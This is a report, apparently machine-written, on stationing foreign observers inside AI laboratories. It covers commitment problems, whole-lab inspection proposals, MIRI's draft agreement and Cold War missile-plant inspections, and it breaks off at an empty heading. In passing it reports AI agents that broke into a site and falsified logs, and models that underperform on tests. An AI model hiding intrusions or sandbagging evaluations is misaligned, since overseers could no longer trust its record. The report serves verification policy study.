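# Foreign Observers Living and Working Inside a Leading State's AI Laboratories

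## What is a resident foreign observer, and what problem is one meant to solve?

A resident foreign observer is a person who works continuously inside an AI laboratory, watches what it does, and reports to someone outside the host state. For example, a Chinese engineer might have a desk on the research floor of an American AI company. Her badge would open most of the doors, and her login would let her read, but not change, the schedule of computing jobs. She would sit in on the meeting where managers decide whether to begin the next large training run, and she would write to Beijing every week. An American might do the same job at an office in Hangzhou.

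No rival state is publicly known to have a resident observer inside a leading state's AI laboratories. The idea comes from arms control and is meant to address the worry that the state ahead in AI will promise restraint, or a fair share of the benefits, and then break the promise once nobody can do anything about it.

In this report, a frontier laboratory is a private or state-run organisation that trains the most capable AI models. The leading state is the one whose laboratories are ahead and whose promises its rivals doubt. The host is whichever state or laboratory admits the observer.

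A resident observer sees the lab's ordinary work every day and notices changes, such as when a team she used to eat lunch with moves to a locked floor. A visiting inspector arrives on a date the host usually knows, so the host can hide things beforehand.

### Monitor, tripwire, hostage

As a monitor, the engineer reports which models are in training, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone is working around a limit that the two governments set. A monitor needs both expertise and access to be of much use.

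A tripwire needs much less of both. It is a small presence whose removal or harm sets off a response by others. If the laboratory locks the engineer out one morning, her government knows by that night that something has changed, even if she never understood the laboratory's code. But the tripwire works only if others would respond to her expulsion.

A hostage, in the old diplomatic sense, is something the maker of a promise values and places in another's power as security. Rulers once sent their sons to each other's courts for this reason. The Chinese engineer is in American hands, so she can secure only China's promises, such as a promise not to steal the model or attack the data centre. A leading state that wants to secure its own promises has to put its own people, or something else it values, in its rival's hands.

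### Who might sit at the desk

The most direct candidate is an inspector from the rival state. Whole-lab inspection, a 2026 proposal, would have American and Chinese inspectors enter each other's AI companies. Her government would believe her reports because it chose her, but she is the candidate the host's security service would least want there.

An international civil servant, such as an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency, works for a body to which both states belong and owes a duty to that body rather than to a home government. That makes her easier for the host state to admit. But her findings must pass through that body before they reach the rival's leaders, and it may take weeks to form a view.

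An American laboratory could take in an official from an ally such as Britain even more easily. But a British official is a weak choice for this purpose, because Britain may also gain from an American breach, so her report that all is well would do little to reassure Beijing.

Exchange scientists come to do research, and one who shares the daily work may well see more than any inspector. But reporting is not part of her job, and if she does it anyway, the host can call it espionage. Across all these groups, the people the host trusts most readily are the ones the rival has least reason to believe.

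### What goes on inside a frontier laboratory

Work on a new model starts with training, which runs on a computing cluster of tens of thousands of specialised chips wired together in one or more data centres. Over weeks or months, the cluster processes an enormous body of text, images and code and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts that material well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training run. The cluster may belong to another company that rents it out, and it may be hundreds of miles from the researchers, so an observer with a desk among them may be far from the machines.

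Post-training turns the raw model into a useful one. People and other models grade its answers, it is rewarded for succeeding at tasks such as programming, and staff test it for dangerous abilities. A model can become much more capable at this stage without a new building or chip shipment that outsiders would notice.

A laboratory's staff also use a model internally before it goes on sale, to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. A rival that studies only the products on sale therefore sees the laboratory as it was some time ago. Serious things can happen in the interval. VOA, the American state broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs.

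What a host government can promise depends on who owns the laboratory. If the state runs it, the government can admit observers and order the staff to cooperate, though military secrecy is likely to cover much of the building. A private company has its own trade secrets, investors and a workforce of many nationalities, and its government needs a law or a contract before it can offer an observer a place there. That government may not know what is happening inside, either. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first need rules obliging their own large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to tell each other. An observer in a private laboratory also sees only that laboratory, so her honest report that nothing is wrong could mislead if the state does its most sensitive work elsewhere.

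### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose a leading state and a rival are in dispute over what AI puts at stake, such as influence, markets and security, and that the whole is worth 100. The figures are invented, but the structure is standard in the study of why wars start. Today the rival could force a confrontation, through sanctions, sabotage or arms, and win 40, but it would lose 15 in the process and end up with 25. It would therefore do at least as well under any peaceful deal that gives it 25 or more. The leader should be glad to offer it 25, which leaves 75 for itself. If the leader would also lose 15 in a confrontation, fighting would leave it with only 45 (its 60, less 15).

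Once the leader's laboratories have made their advance, a confrontation would gain the rival only 10, less than the 15 it would lose by fighting. The rival would then have no threat worth carrying out, and the leader could cut the rival's share to nothing. The leader may sincerely promise today to keep leaving the rival 25, but the rival has no reason to believe this, because after the advance the leader could break the promise without penalty. The rival may therefore prefer to fight now for 25 rather than wait and get nothing. The two states would then lose a combined 30 that a believable promise would have saved.

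Political scientists call this a commitment problem. More information about the present does not solve it, because both sides can know every number above and still end up in the fight. The leader could in principle hand over the 25 all at once and irreversibly, but security and influence can rarely be transferred that way.

An observer may help the rival find out sooner that the leader is breaking its word, but she does not stop the leader from advancing or keep the rival's prospects from falling from 40 to 10. The danger is a breakout, a quick move from keeping an agreement to gaining a decisive advantage by breaking it. Suppose a breakout takes a year and the observer notices it after three months, when a confrontation would still bring the rival 35.

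| When the rival acts | What it wins | Cost | What it is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Three months into a breakout, after a warning | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| After the leader's advance | 10 | 15 | −5 |

With the warning, the rival has every reason to act, because it can still secure 20 and would otherwise get nothing. The leader can anticipate this. It gets 75 by keeping the deal, 100 from a breach that nobody notices, and 50 (65 less 15) from the confrontation that follows if the observer catches the breach early. If *p* is the chance that she catches it in time, breaking the promise is worth 50*p* + 100(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 75 only when *p* is above one half. On these numbers, an observer who catches breaches in time slightly more often than not would give the leader enough reason to keep its promise.

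All of this depends on the 35, however. If the breakout takes a week, or if the rival's government spends nine months arguing about what the report means, the warning comes too late to act on. A less obvious problem is that the leader might pull far ahead without breaking any promise. The observer would then have no breach to report, and an accurate report of the lead could provoke the confrontation she was there to prevent.

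### Where governments stand

The United States and China have agreed to something much smaller, a government dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said in a May 2026 statement on gov.cn that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in Beijing. It got a name and a date during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was to take place by November, and the two countries also agreed to set up the incident channel, according to the wording in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese and American governments' passages side by side, and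 they are nearly identical apart from the name. Neither passage provides for inspection, verification or access to laboratories.

Even the channel is still mostly undefined. The announcement gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify a message or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, suggested to VOA that the two sides would focus on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that knocks a hospital offline. That would be useful, but it does little for the commitment problem, because each government decides what to send and one in the middle of a breakout could choose not to report it.

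In an earlier attempt, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the talks drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, though the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) also lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that the Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed. It counts only one concrete understanding that the two countries had reached on AI, a statement in late 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

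On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a speech in New York, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned against illusions about their differences. Testing practice is the closest either government has come to the inside of a laboratory, but Bessent offered only to compare methods and did not offer to let anyone watch them in use.

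Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. This goes further than the 2024 nuclear statement, at least in words. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how it would work, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

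*Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) article for The Epoch Times, reports that Trump spoke that day of "joint guardrails" and also said that "whoever wins SI wins". A rival that believes the second remark is in the same position as the state in the example, which is offered 25 now but has no way to hold the winner to it later. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. VOA reported him as saying that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

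On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including access through computing power rented in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

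## What has been proposed for AI laboratories?

Researchers outside government have gone much further than Washington and Beijing in working out how rival states might inspect each other's AI laboratories. In August, Choussat and Khoja (2026) proposed the most direct version, which they called whole-lab inspection, in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation.

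A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Many people, including some who wanted a slowdown deal with China, thought one was unworkable for now. They argued that governments would accept only monitoring devices that protected their secrets, and that a determined state could still fool such devices, for instance by extracting the secret key from a chip. Choussat and Khoja reply that people can do the checking today, provided that both states are willing to show each other almost everything.

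### Whole-lab inspection

The American and Chinese inspectors would work beside the staff of the other country's AI companies, in offices and data centres, where they could examine the machines and question employees. They would also have read-only access to the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip activity. Choussat and Khoja compare this to the access a company's chief information security officer has, but without the power to operate anything.

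Choussat and Khoja expect the access to be easy to set up because, by their account, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment. No inspector could read all of these records, so she might have AI agents search them and flag possible violations. Under their proposal, she could use either trusted outside agents or the company's own. The company's own agents seem risky, since a host that wanted to hide a project could make them overlook it.

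Their most important rule is a limit on AI systems designing better AI systems with little human involvement. They fear this would move too fast for people to supervise and would soon produce systems more capable than their supervisors. To enforce the limit, the Chinese engineer with a desk in an American laboratory would sort the laboratory's computing jobs by size, open the largest and check whether they were research into making models more capable. She would also monitor how long AI agents worked without a person involved and how much computing power the laboratory used to run its own models internally. No AI system would be allowed to start a training run or approve a release.

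Inspectors would also police post-training. They would measure how much it improved a model, and if the gain was too large, they could bar the model's release or forbid the kind of training that produced it. They could see from the training data which abilities the company was trying to improve. Training that made a model harder to misuse could go ahead, as could narrow work in medicine, but training that made it better at programming might not.

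This part of the plan needs tests that work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that developers may deliberately make a model underperform in a test, or that the model may do so itself. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. An inspector who can read the logs has a better chance of spotting a faked result than an outside tester. But she would probably find it easier to check which jobs ran than to judge how capable the resulting model is.

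It is also unclear how the inspectors would stop anything. Choussat and Khoja write of them enforcing limits and disallowing releases, but inspectors with read-only access cannot halt a training run. Someone with authority over the company, usually the host government, would have to act on their findings. This works if the company is hiding a breach from its government. If the government ordered the breach, a Chinese inspector could only warn Beijing. Choussat and Khoja do not say whom inspectors would report to, though those from a rival state would presumably report to their own government. Nor do they say how many inspectors there would be or whether a host could reject individuals, which would let it keep out the most expert.

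### Finding a laboratory that nobody declared

To find projects hidden outside the inspected companies, Choussat and Khoja would require the leading chip producers to hand over detailed records of what they made and who bought it. Inspectors would compare those records with the computing power at the declared sites, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for any missing chips.

Even if inspectors could account for 99 per cent of a country's advanced chips, the missing 1 per cent would matter. If the records showed a million chips, for example, 10,000 would be missing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would take two years to perform a trillion trillion arithmetic operations. That is about a third of what the Chinese company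 DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. If the 10,000 missing chips were H100s and worked together just as efficiently, they could perform the same number of operations in about 28 hours.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A state might therefore spread its missing chips over many small sites, and Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let separate data centres train a model together. They also note that millions of AI chips were already in use without any central record. China also makes some AI chips, and the sales records for those would come from companies that Beijing can pressure.

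Some sites, such as classified military projects, might be easy to find but impossible to enter, and no one can learn what goes on there by counting chips. Supporters of inspection can answer that a refusal is grounds for action, much as governments pressure a country that bars nuclear inspectors from an enrichment plant, but this works only if the other side is willing to apply the pressure.

Choussat and Khoja argue that if either state refused inspectors, or admitted them and later expelled them, its rival could still slow its AI development through deterrence. The rival could cut off its supply of chips through export controls or sabotage important suppliers. It could also attack training runs directly, by inserting corrupted data or by damaging the chips with malware like Stuxnet, which wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010.

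The United States is better placed to do this than China. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Export controls on chips are therefore mainly available to the United States. If the United States were the leading state and expelled its Chinese inspectors, China would have to rely more on sabotage and cyberattacks, which carry a greater risk of war. Choussat and Khoja also claim that little would be lost by sharing so much, because AI companies' secrets leak anyway. Security services are unlikely to accept that claim.

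### Inspectors who can refuse a training run

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, want a halt that could last for decades and have drafted an agreement for one. The United States and China would lead it. The agreement would ban training runs of more than a trillion trillion operations, apart from agreed exceptions. Anyone planning a run between one hundredth of that limit and the limit itself would have to report it and get permission first.

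American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve such a run in writing, and either side could refuse. They would check that the code used only techniques on an agreed list, and they could not take away any data or storage devices. The need for their approval would give them a power that inspectors with read-only access lack, because a host that locked them out could not lawfully start another run of that size and would have to stop training or openly break the agreement.

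The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility and under continuous checks. These might involve resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and heat, or rerunning some of the declared jobs to see whether the owner had described them truthfully. If the checks could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or some other approved method would confirm that they stayed off. However, foreign inspectors might get less physical access at sensitive sites, which are the ones a rival would most want to see.

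Restrictions on research are harder to check, because a few people with ordinary computers might make an important advance. Scher and colleagues would place American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories, and have officials from both countries interview researchers. The number of interviews looks manageable, since they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, only hundreds of whom are critical to the most advanced work. But a researcher's home state could supervise the interview, and few people would reveal a secret government programme with their own government listening. In an earlier report, Scher and Thiergart had suggested a better arrangement, with interviews held in neutral places and guarantees of privacy and safety.

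Findings would go to a joint technical body, which would have to pass everything unfiltered to Washington and Beijing. This would avoid much of the usual delay of reporting through an international organisation. Each country would also keep gathering its own intelligence, and both would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

A suspicious government could ask for a challenge inspection, a search of a particular site at short notice. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving it. But the agreement's governing council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, would have to approve each search by consensus, so either country could block a search of its own sites. Each would also have a say over who was on the inspection team. A state could use these rules to stall during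 a breakout, when its rival most needs a quick answer.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that combines inspection with enforcement. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI hardware. A state that left the agreement would still face that threat, and before leaving it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

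### How much should depend on people?

Scher and Thiergart give foreign inspectors a smaller part. Their inspectors would visit data centres, check a random sample of the chips against a register and set up cameras to make sure no chips left the building. In time, chips might report their own location securely, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this was at least two years away. Until then, physical access can often make up for the missing technology. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they judged that both could be ready within a year.

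Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about letting a foreign official handle a model. A thorough test may require the tester to retrain the model and work directly with its weights, and few governments would trust a rival's employee with those. They suggest that the two states might instead build an AI system together to run the tests and report only the results. Both sides would then have to trust that system, which may be no easier than trusting a foreign tester.

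Other researchers propose using six largely independent checks at once, so that a state that evaded one would still face the rest. Three are technical and use either security features built into AI chips or separate devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The overlap would make each inspector less important, but engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices.

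| Plan | Where the inspectors are | Who receives their findings | What depends on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | Resident in laboratories and data centres | Presumably their own governments | Nearly everything, with chip records as support |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Resident at some data centres and in selected organisations; visiting for interviews and challenge inspections | A joint technical body, which passes everything to Washington and Beijing | Approval of larger training runs, and much of the chip monitoring until secure devices exist |
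| MIRI's earlier report | Mostly visiting, with cameras left behind | International authorities | Checks that technology cannot yet do, with interviews and whistleblowers as a supplement |

### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

American officials faced a similar choice after the Second World War and decided that inspectors would not be enough. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company called the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They completed the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March 1946.

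The consultants recognized that a country could mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful reasons and still end up with the material for a bomb. If every country did this for itself, inspectors would have to search a large, lawful industry for small diversions and guess at each government's intentions. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers policing other people's work, and less able inspectors might not know what to look for.

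The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and run the plants that could produce material for bombs, while countries kept safer activities, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. Because the Authority's staff would do their own research, they would understand the field and notice new dangers early. Policing would also be simpler, since any national plant of the dangerous kind would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The Authority would spread its plants among different countries, and a government that seized the ones on its soil would immediately alert the others.

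The consultants' doubts about inspectors apply quite directly to whole-lab inspection. An engineer who spends three years reading other people's logs will probably fall behind the researchers who write them, and the best candidates may prefer to do the research themselves. The MIRI draft avoids some of this by halting progress in the field. Its inspectors compare code with a list of known techniques, and a large undeclared cluster breaks the rules whatever its purpose. But Scher and colleagues do not want an international body to start building advanced AI now, because they think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. They mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for ending the halt.

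President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the atomic plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it before presenting it in June 1946. He kept the Authority but added punishments for violators, and he insisted that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing ones to come first, and it refused to give up its veto. It also faced a commitment problem, because it would have had to open its territory and hand over control of its uranium while trusting the Americans to disarm later. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where Moscow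 had a veto, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

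## Have rivals ever stationed inspectors at each other's weapons plants?

The United States and the Soviet Union did, and at one plant the inspectors stayed for 21 years. The Soviet Union had refused to open its territory under the 1946 plan, but in July 1988 it let American inspectors settle at the gate of a missile factory. Soviet inspectors arrived at a rocket plant in Utah the same day. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) is the official history of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the American government created to run its own inspections and escort the Soviet ones. The Federation of American Scientists has put the chapter on the two plants online. Harahan writes that neither country had ever agreed to round-the-clock inspection of a weapons plant before, so neither had any experience of it.

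The two governments had signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors could watch the destruction, but it was harder to be sure that neither side was building replacements.

Under Article XI of the treaty, printed in full in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, each side could keep a permanent watch on the gates of certain plants in the other's territory for 13 years. These were plants that assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked like a stage of a banned one. The Soviet Union had such a plant at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The United States had none, so to reciprocate it opened Hercules Plant Number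 1 at Magna, near Salt Lake City, to Soviet inspectors. That plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987.

### Why a gate was enough

Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long respectively, according to Harahan, so the Americans had to be able to spot a 20-centimetre difference inside a sealed canister.

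The inspectors could do this without entering the plant, and the treaty gave them no right to enter it. A missile has no military use until it leaves the factory, and it is too big to leave unnoticed. The treaty's inspection rules also limited the plant's exits. Every vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20's longest stage had to use a single portal, with at most one road and one railway line. The plant could have at most two other exits, both with sensors, and aircraft could land inside the fence only in an emergency.

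The host had to declare each large shipment before it reached the portal, where the inspectors could weigh and measure the vehicle. A vehicle too small or too light to hold a banned missile drove on. If the vehicle was big enough but the host said it held no missile, the inspectors could look inside, and the host had to prove that any large container was harmless. If the host said it held a missile, they could measure the canister and take an X-ray image of the contents. Eight times a year, they could also have the end of a canister opened and look in.

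Eight random openings a year were more likely to catch large-scale cheating than a single hidden missile. If Votkinsk shipped 80 missiles a year, an invented figure, and one were an SS-20, the inspectors would find it only one time in ten. If ten were SS-20s, they would find at least one about two times in three. A single hidden missile would have changed little between two countries with thousands of warheads.

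Monitoring the gate could not reveal missiles that had left before the inspectors came. In March 1990 it emerged that East Germany had 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, another banned type that Votkinsk had once assembled. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990).

### Living at the gate

Colonel Douglas Englund led the first 24 Americans to Votkinsk, and Colonel Anatoly Samarin brought a Soviet team of about the same size to Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. Military officers commanded the American team, but by September 1988 it included 23 employees of a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, among them engineers, linguists and chefs.

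The Americans always patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter in pairs, and they watched the portal in shifts. When they measured something, Soviet escorts stood by with an interpreter. Harahan writes that at the end of each month the team compiled its measurements in a report with two originals, one for each government. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. The Soviet inspectors there began with a tape measure and a fixed rod, which they used to check whether any cargo was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the dimensions of a Pershing II's first stage.

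Phyllis Sanders, a trauma nurse from California, came to Votkinsk in 1991 to look after the inspectors' health, but she also had to take turns on watch. She monitored traffic for 12 hours at a time from a small metal building full of equipment. In a letter that Harahan reprints, she describes 30 people confined to about two and a half acres. They had to ask a full day ahead to go out, the hosts refused about half the time, and an escort always went with them.

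### What the hosts kept to themselves

Each government proposed a list of resident inspectors, and the other had 20 days to strike off anyone it found unacceptable. The inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, but only for leisure and with permission. The host examined their equipment on arrival. If they wanted a photograph of the site, they had to ask their escort to take it, and each side kept a print. They had a right to call their embassy, but over the host's telephone lines, so they presumably assumed someone was listening. In Utah, Soviet inspectors gave talks to local clubs and went to sports events, Harahan writes, but the Americans did not let them visit private homes.

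In return, the inspectors had diplomatic immunity, their hosts could not enter their living quarters without consent, and the treaty forbade interference with their monitoring equipment.

Both hosts had reason to be wary. Englund and Colonel George Connell, who took turns commanding the American site, had both been military attachés in Moscow. Scott Ritter, a Marine intelligence officer who was also on the first team, recalls in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart* that many of the agency's staff came from the American military liaison mission, which had spent years observing Soviet forces in East Germany. The Soviet Union could accept such inspectors because they stayed outside the fence.

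### The railcar of March 1990

The X-ray machine, CargoScan, caused the worst dispute. Soviet negotiators had proposed that inspectors use imaging devices, and in April 1988 the Americans showed a Soviet delegation a full-scale model of the equipment. But Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents, the finished machine and the procedures for using it. The two governments did not sign a memorandum on the details until December 1989. Justin Lifflander, an inspector at Votkinsk, writes in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that American opponents of the treaty, such as Senator Jesse Helms, pointed to the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty.

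In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready, but the Soviets disagreed. They raised questions about X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. According to the Los Angeles Times, they were mainly concerned that the machine might photograph more of the missile than was necessary to establish its dimensions. Lifflander writes that they also worried about what a powerful X-ray would do to solid rocket fuel.

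On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came through the gate. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviet officials refused. Both sides agreed to move the car into a building in the American compound, where it stood for eight days while diplomats argued. Lifflander remembers the Soviet guards laying their rifles on the floor while people tossed a foam football around.

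On 9 March the plant's officials announced that the car was leaving. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that they had denied his government its treaty rights. He then asked them to open the canister, and they did. The inspectors shone torches inside and counted three stages, so the missile appeared to be an SS-25. The car left without a scan, and two more left the same day after only a manual inspection, Harahan writes.

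The inspectors could not stop a train, but Washington knew exactly which cars had left and what the inspectors had been able to check. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. Each government then sent a small delegation to Votkinsk, and in five days they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the machine effective. It was scanning railcars by the end of the month. According to Lifflander, the Americans classed the affair as an "ambiguity" and not a violation, which probably made it easier for Moscow to give way.

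### How the watch ended

The INF ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001. By then the United States had carried out 851 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successor states had carried out 540, according to a State Department fact sheet from that month. Soviet and later Russian inspectors remained at Magna until the inspection regime ended.

The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, but they were now counting missiles that Russia was allowed to have. Mobile missiles are hard to count once they have left the factory, and the inspectors gave the United States a good total, as Brookings' *The End of START* explains. This also offered some protection against breakout, a sudden build-up beyond the treaty's limits. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) says the purpose was to be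 confident that Russia was not building extra missiles of a kind designed to be hard to find.

Russia had a similar right to watch a plant in Utah that made the American Peacekeeper missile. *“Bulava” Was Left Unsupervised*, a Russian press article published in translation by Watching America, says the Americans asked the Russian inspectors to leave when production there stopped. If that is correct, Americans were still stationed at a working Russian plant when Russians were no longer stationed at an American one.

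Russia wanted no monitoring of missile plants in the next treaty, RIA Novosti reported in *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009). The United States pressed for an extension and Russia refused, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). Democrats and Republicans argued over who was to blame. Democrats said the Bush administration had already conceded the point in an unpublished agreement the year before, The Washington Times (2009) reported.

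The last 20 inspectors left on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired. An agreement from that October, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), required them to write a final monthly report and hand back their buildings, including three residences. The next treaty, New START, relied on visiting inspectors, and those visits later stopped too.

### Could an AI laboratory have a gate?

A trained AI model has almost none of the properties that made missiles easy to watch. Its weights are a file, and an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection could send out a one-terabyte file in less than 14 minutes. An employee could also carry it out on a drive in a pocket. An inspector at the door would have to search every pocket and interpret the data on every outgoing cable, most of which would be carrying customers' traffic. Random checks would not help much either, because one stolen or hidden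 copy is enough, whereas a cheat at Votkinsk would have needed many missiles, each of which added to the risk of discovery.

A model also does not have to leave the laboratory to be used. An SS-20 threatens nobody while it is in its factory, but a laboratory can use a new model internally, so a state could carry out an entire breakout behind a perfectly guarded gate. Inspectors also cannot distinguish a permitted model from a forbidden one by length or weight. The closest substitute is the amount of computing used in training, but that measure leaves out the gains from post-training.

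Chips are more like missiles, because they are physical objects and a frontier laboratory needs thousands of them. Inspectors at a data centre's loading dock could count the racks entering and leaving, much as the Soviet team checked lorries in Utah. The count would help show that a declared site was not supplying a secret one, though it would not reveal what the chips were computing.

The arrangements around the gate are easier to copy. Reciprocity gave each host a reason to treat the other side's inspectors well, because what happened at one site soon affected the other. Harahan writes that Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues at Magna, Utah, so Englund and Connell would fly there to see for themselves. American and Chinese observers could protect each other in the same way. But a leading state's laboratories have more to reveal than its rival's, and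 the experience at Votkinsk suggests that a host loses interest once it is giving more than it gets.

The treaty also prevented many arguments by fixing in advance how many inspectors could come, how far they could travel and how often they could open a canister. Whole-lab inspection would need equally precise limits.

Agreeing on equipment took much longer. Twenty months passed between the inspectors' arrival and the first regular use of CargoScan, a machine that only had to show the size and number of a missile's stages. The inspectors could do their job in the meantime because the treaty also let them open canisters and use tape measures. An AI agreement that depended on new monitoring devices would need an equally crude check that worked from the first day.

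The treaty also created a Special Verification Commission, which either side could convene to settle disputes and improve the rules. It met 26 times in 13 years, and the governments made 16 amendments to their memorandum on inspection procedures, according to the State Department fact sheet. A similar body would be useful for AI, where methods change faster than they did in missile factories. It would also have to work faster. The CargoScan dispute took most of a month to settle, which did little harm because only three missiles had left unscanned, but a laboratory could finish a training run in that time.

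The largest difference is that inspection of a whole AI lab would require the host to show much more than either side did at Votkinsk or Magna. The Soviet Union let Americans live beside one of its most secret factories, but it objected to an X-ray that might reveal more than a missile's dimensions.

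## What happened when foreign scientists worked inside nuclear weapons laboratories?

Foreign scientists have had much more access to nuclear weapons work than the inspectors at Votkinsk, who had no right to go past the fence. British scientists helped design the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and one of them was a Soviet spy. Half a century later, American scientists visited the laboratory's counterparts in Russia and China. The visits built friendships and gave governments their first look inside. None of these scientists was there to report broken promises, and most of the arrangements ended when a government no longer wanted them.

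### The British at Los Alamos

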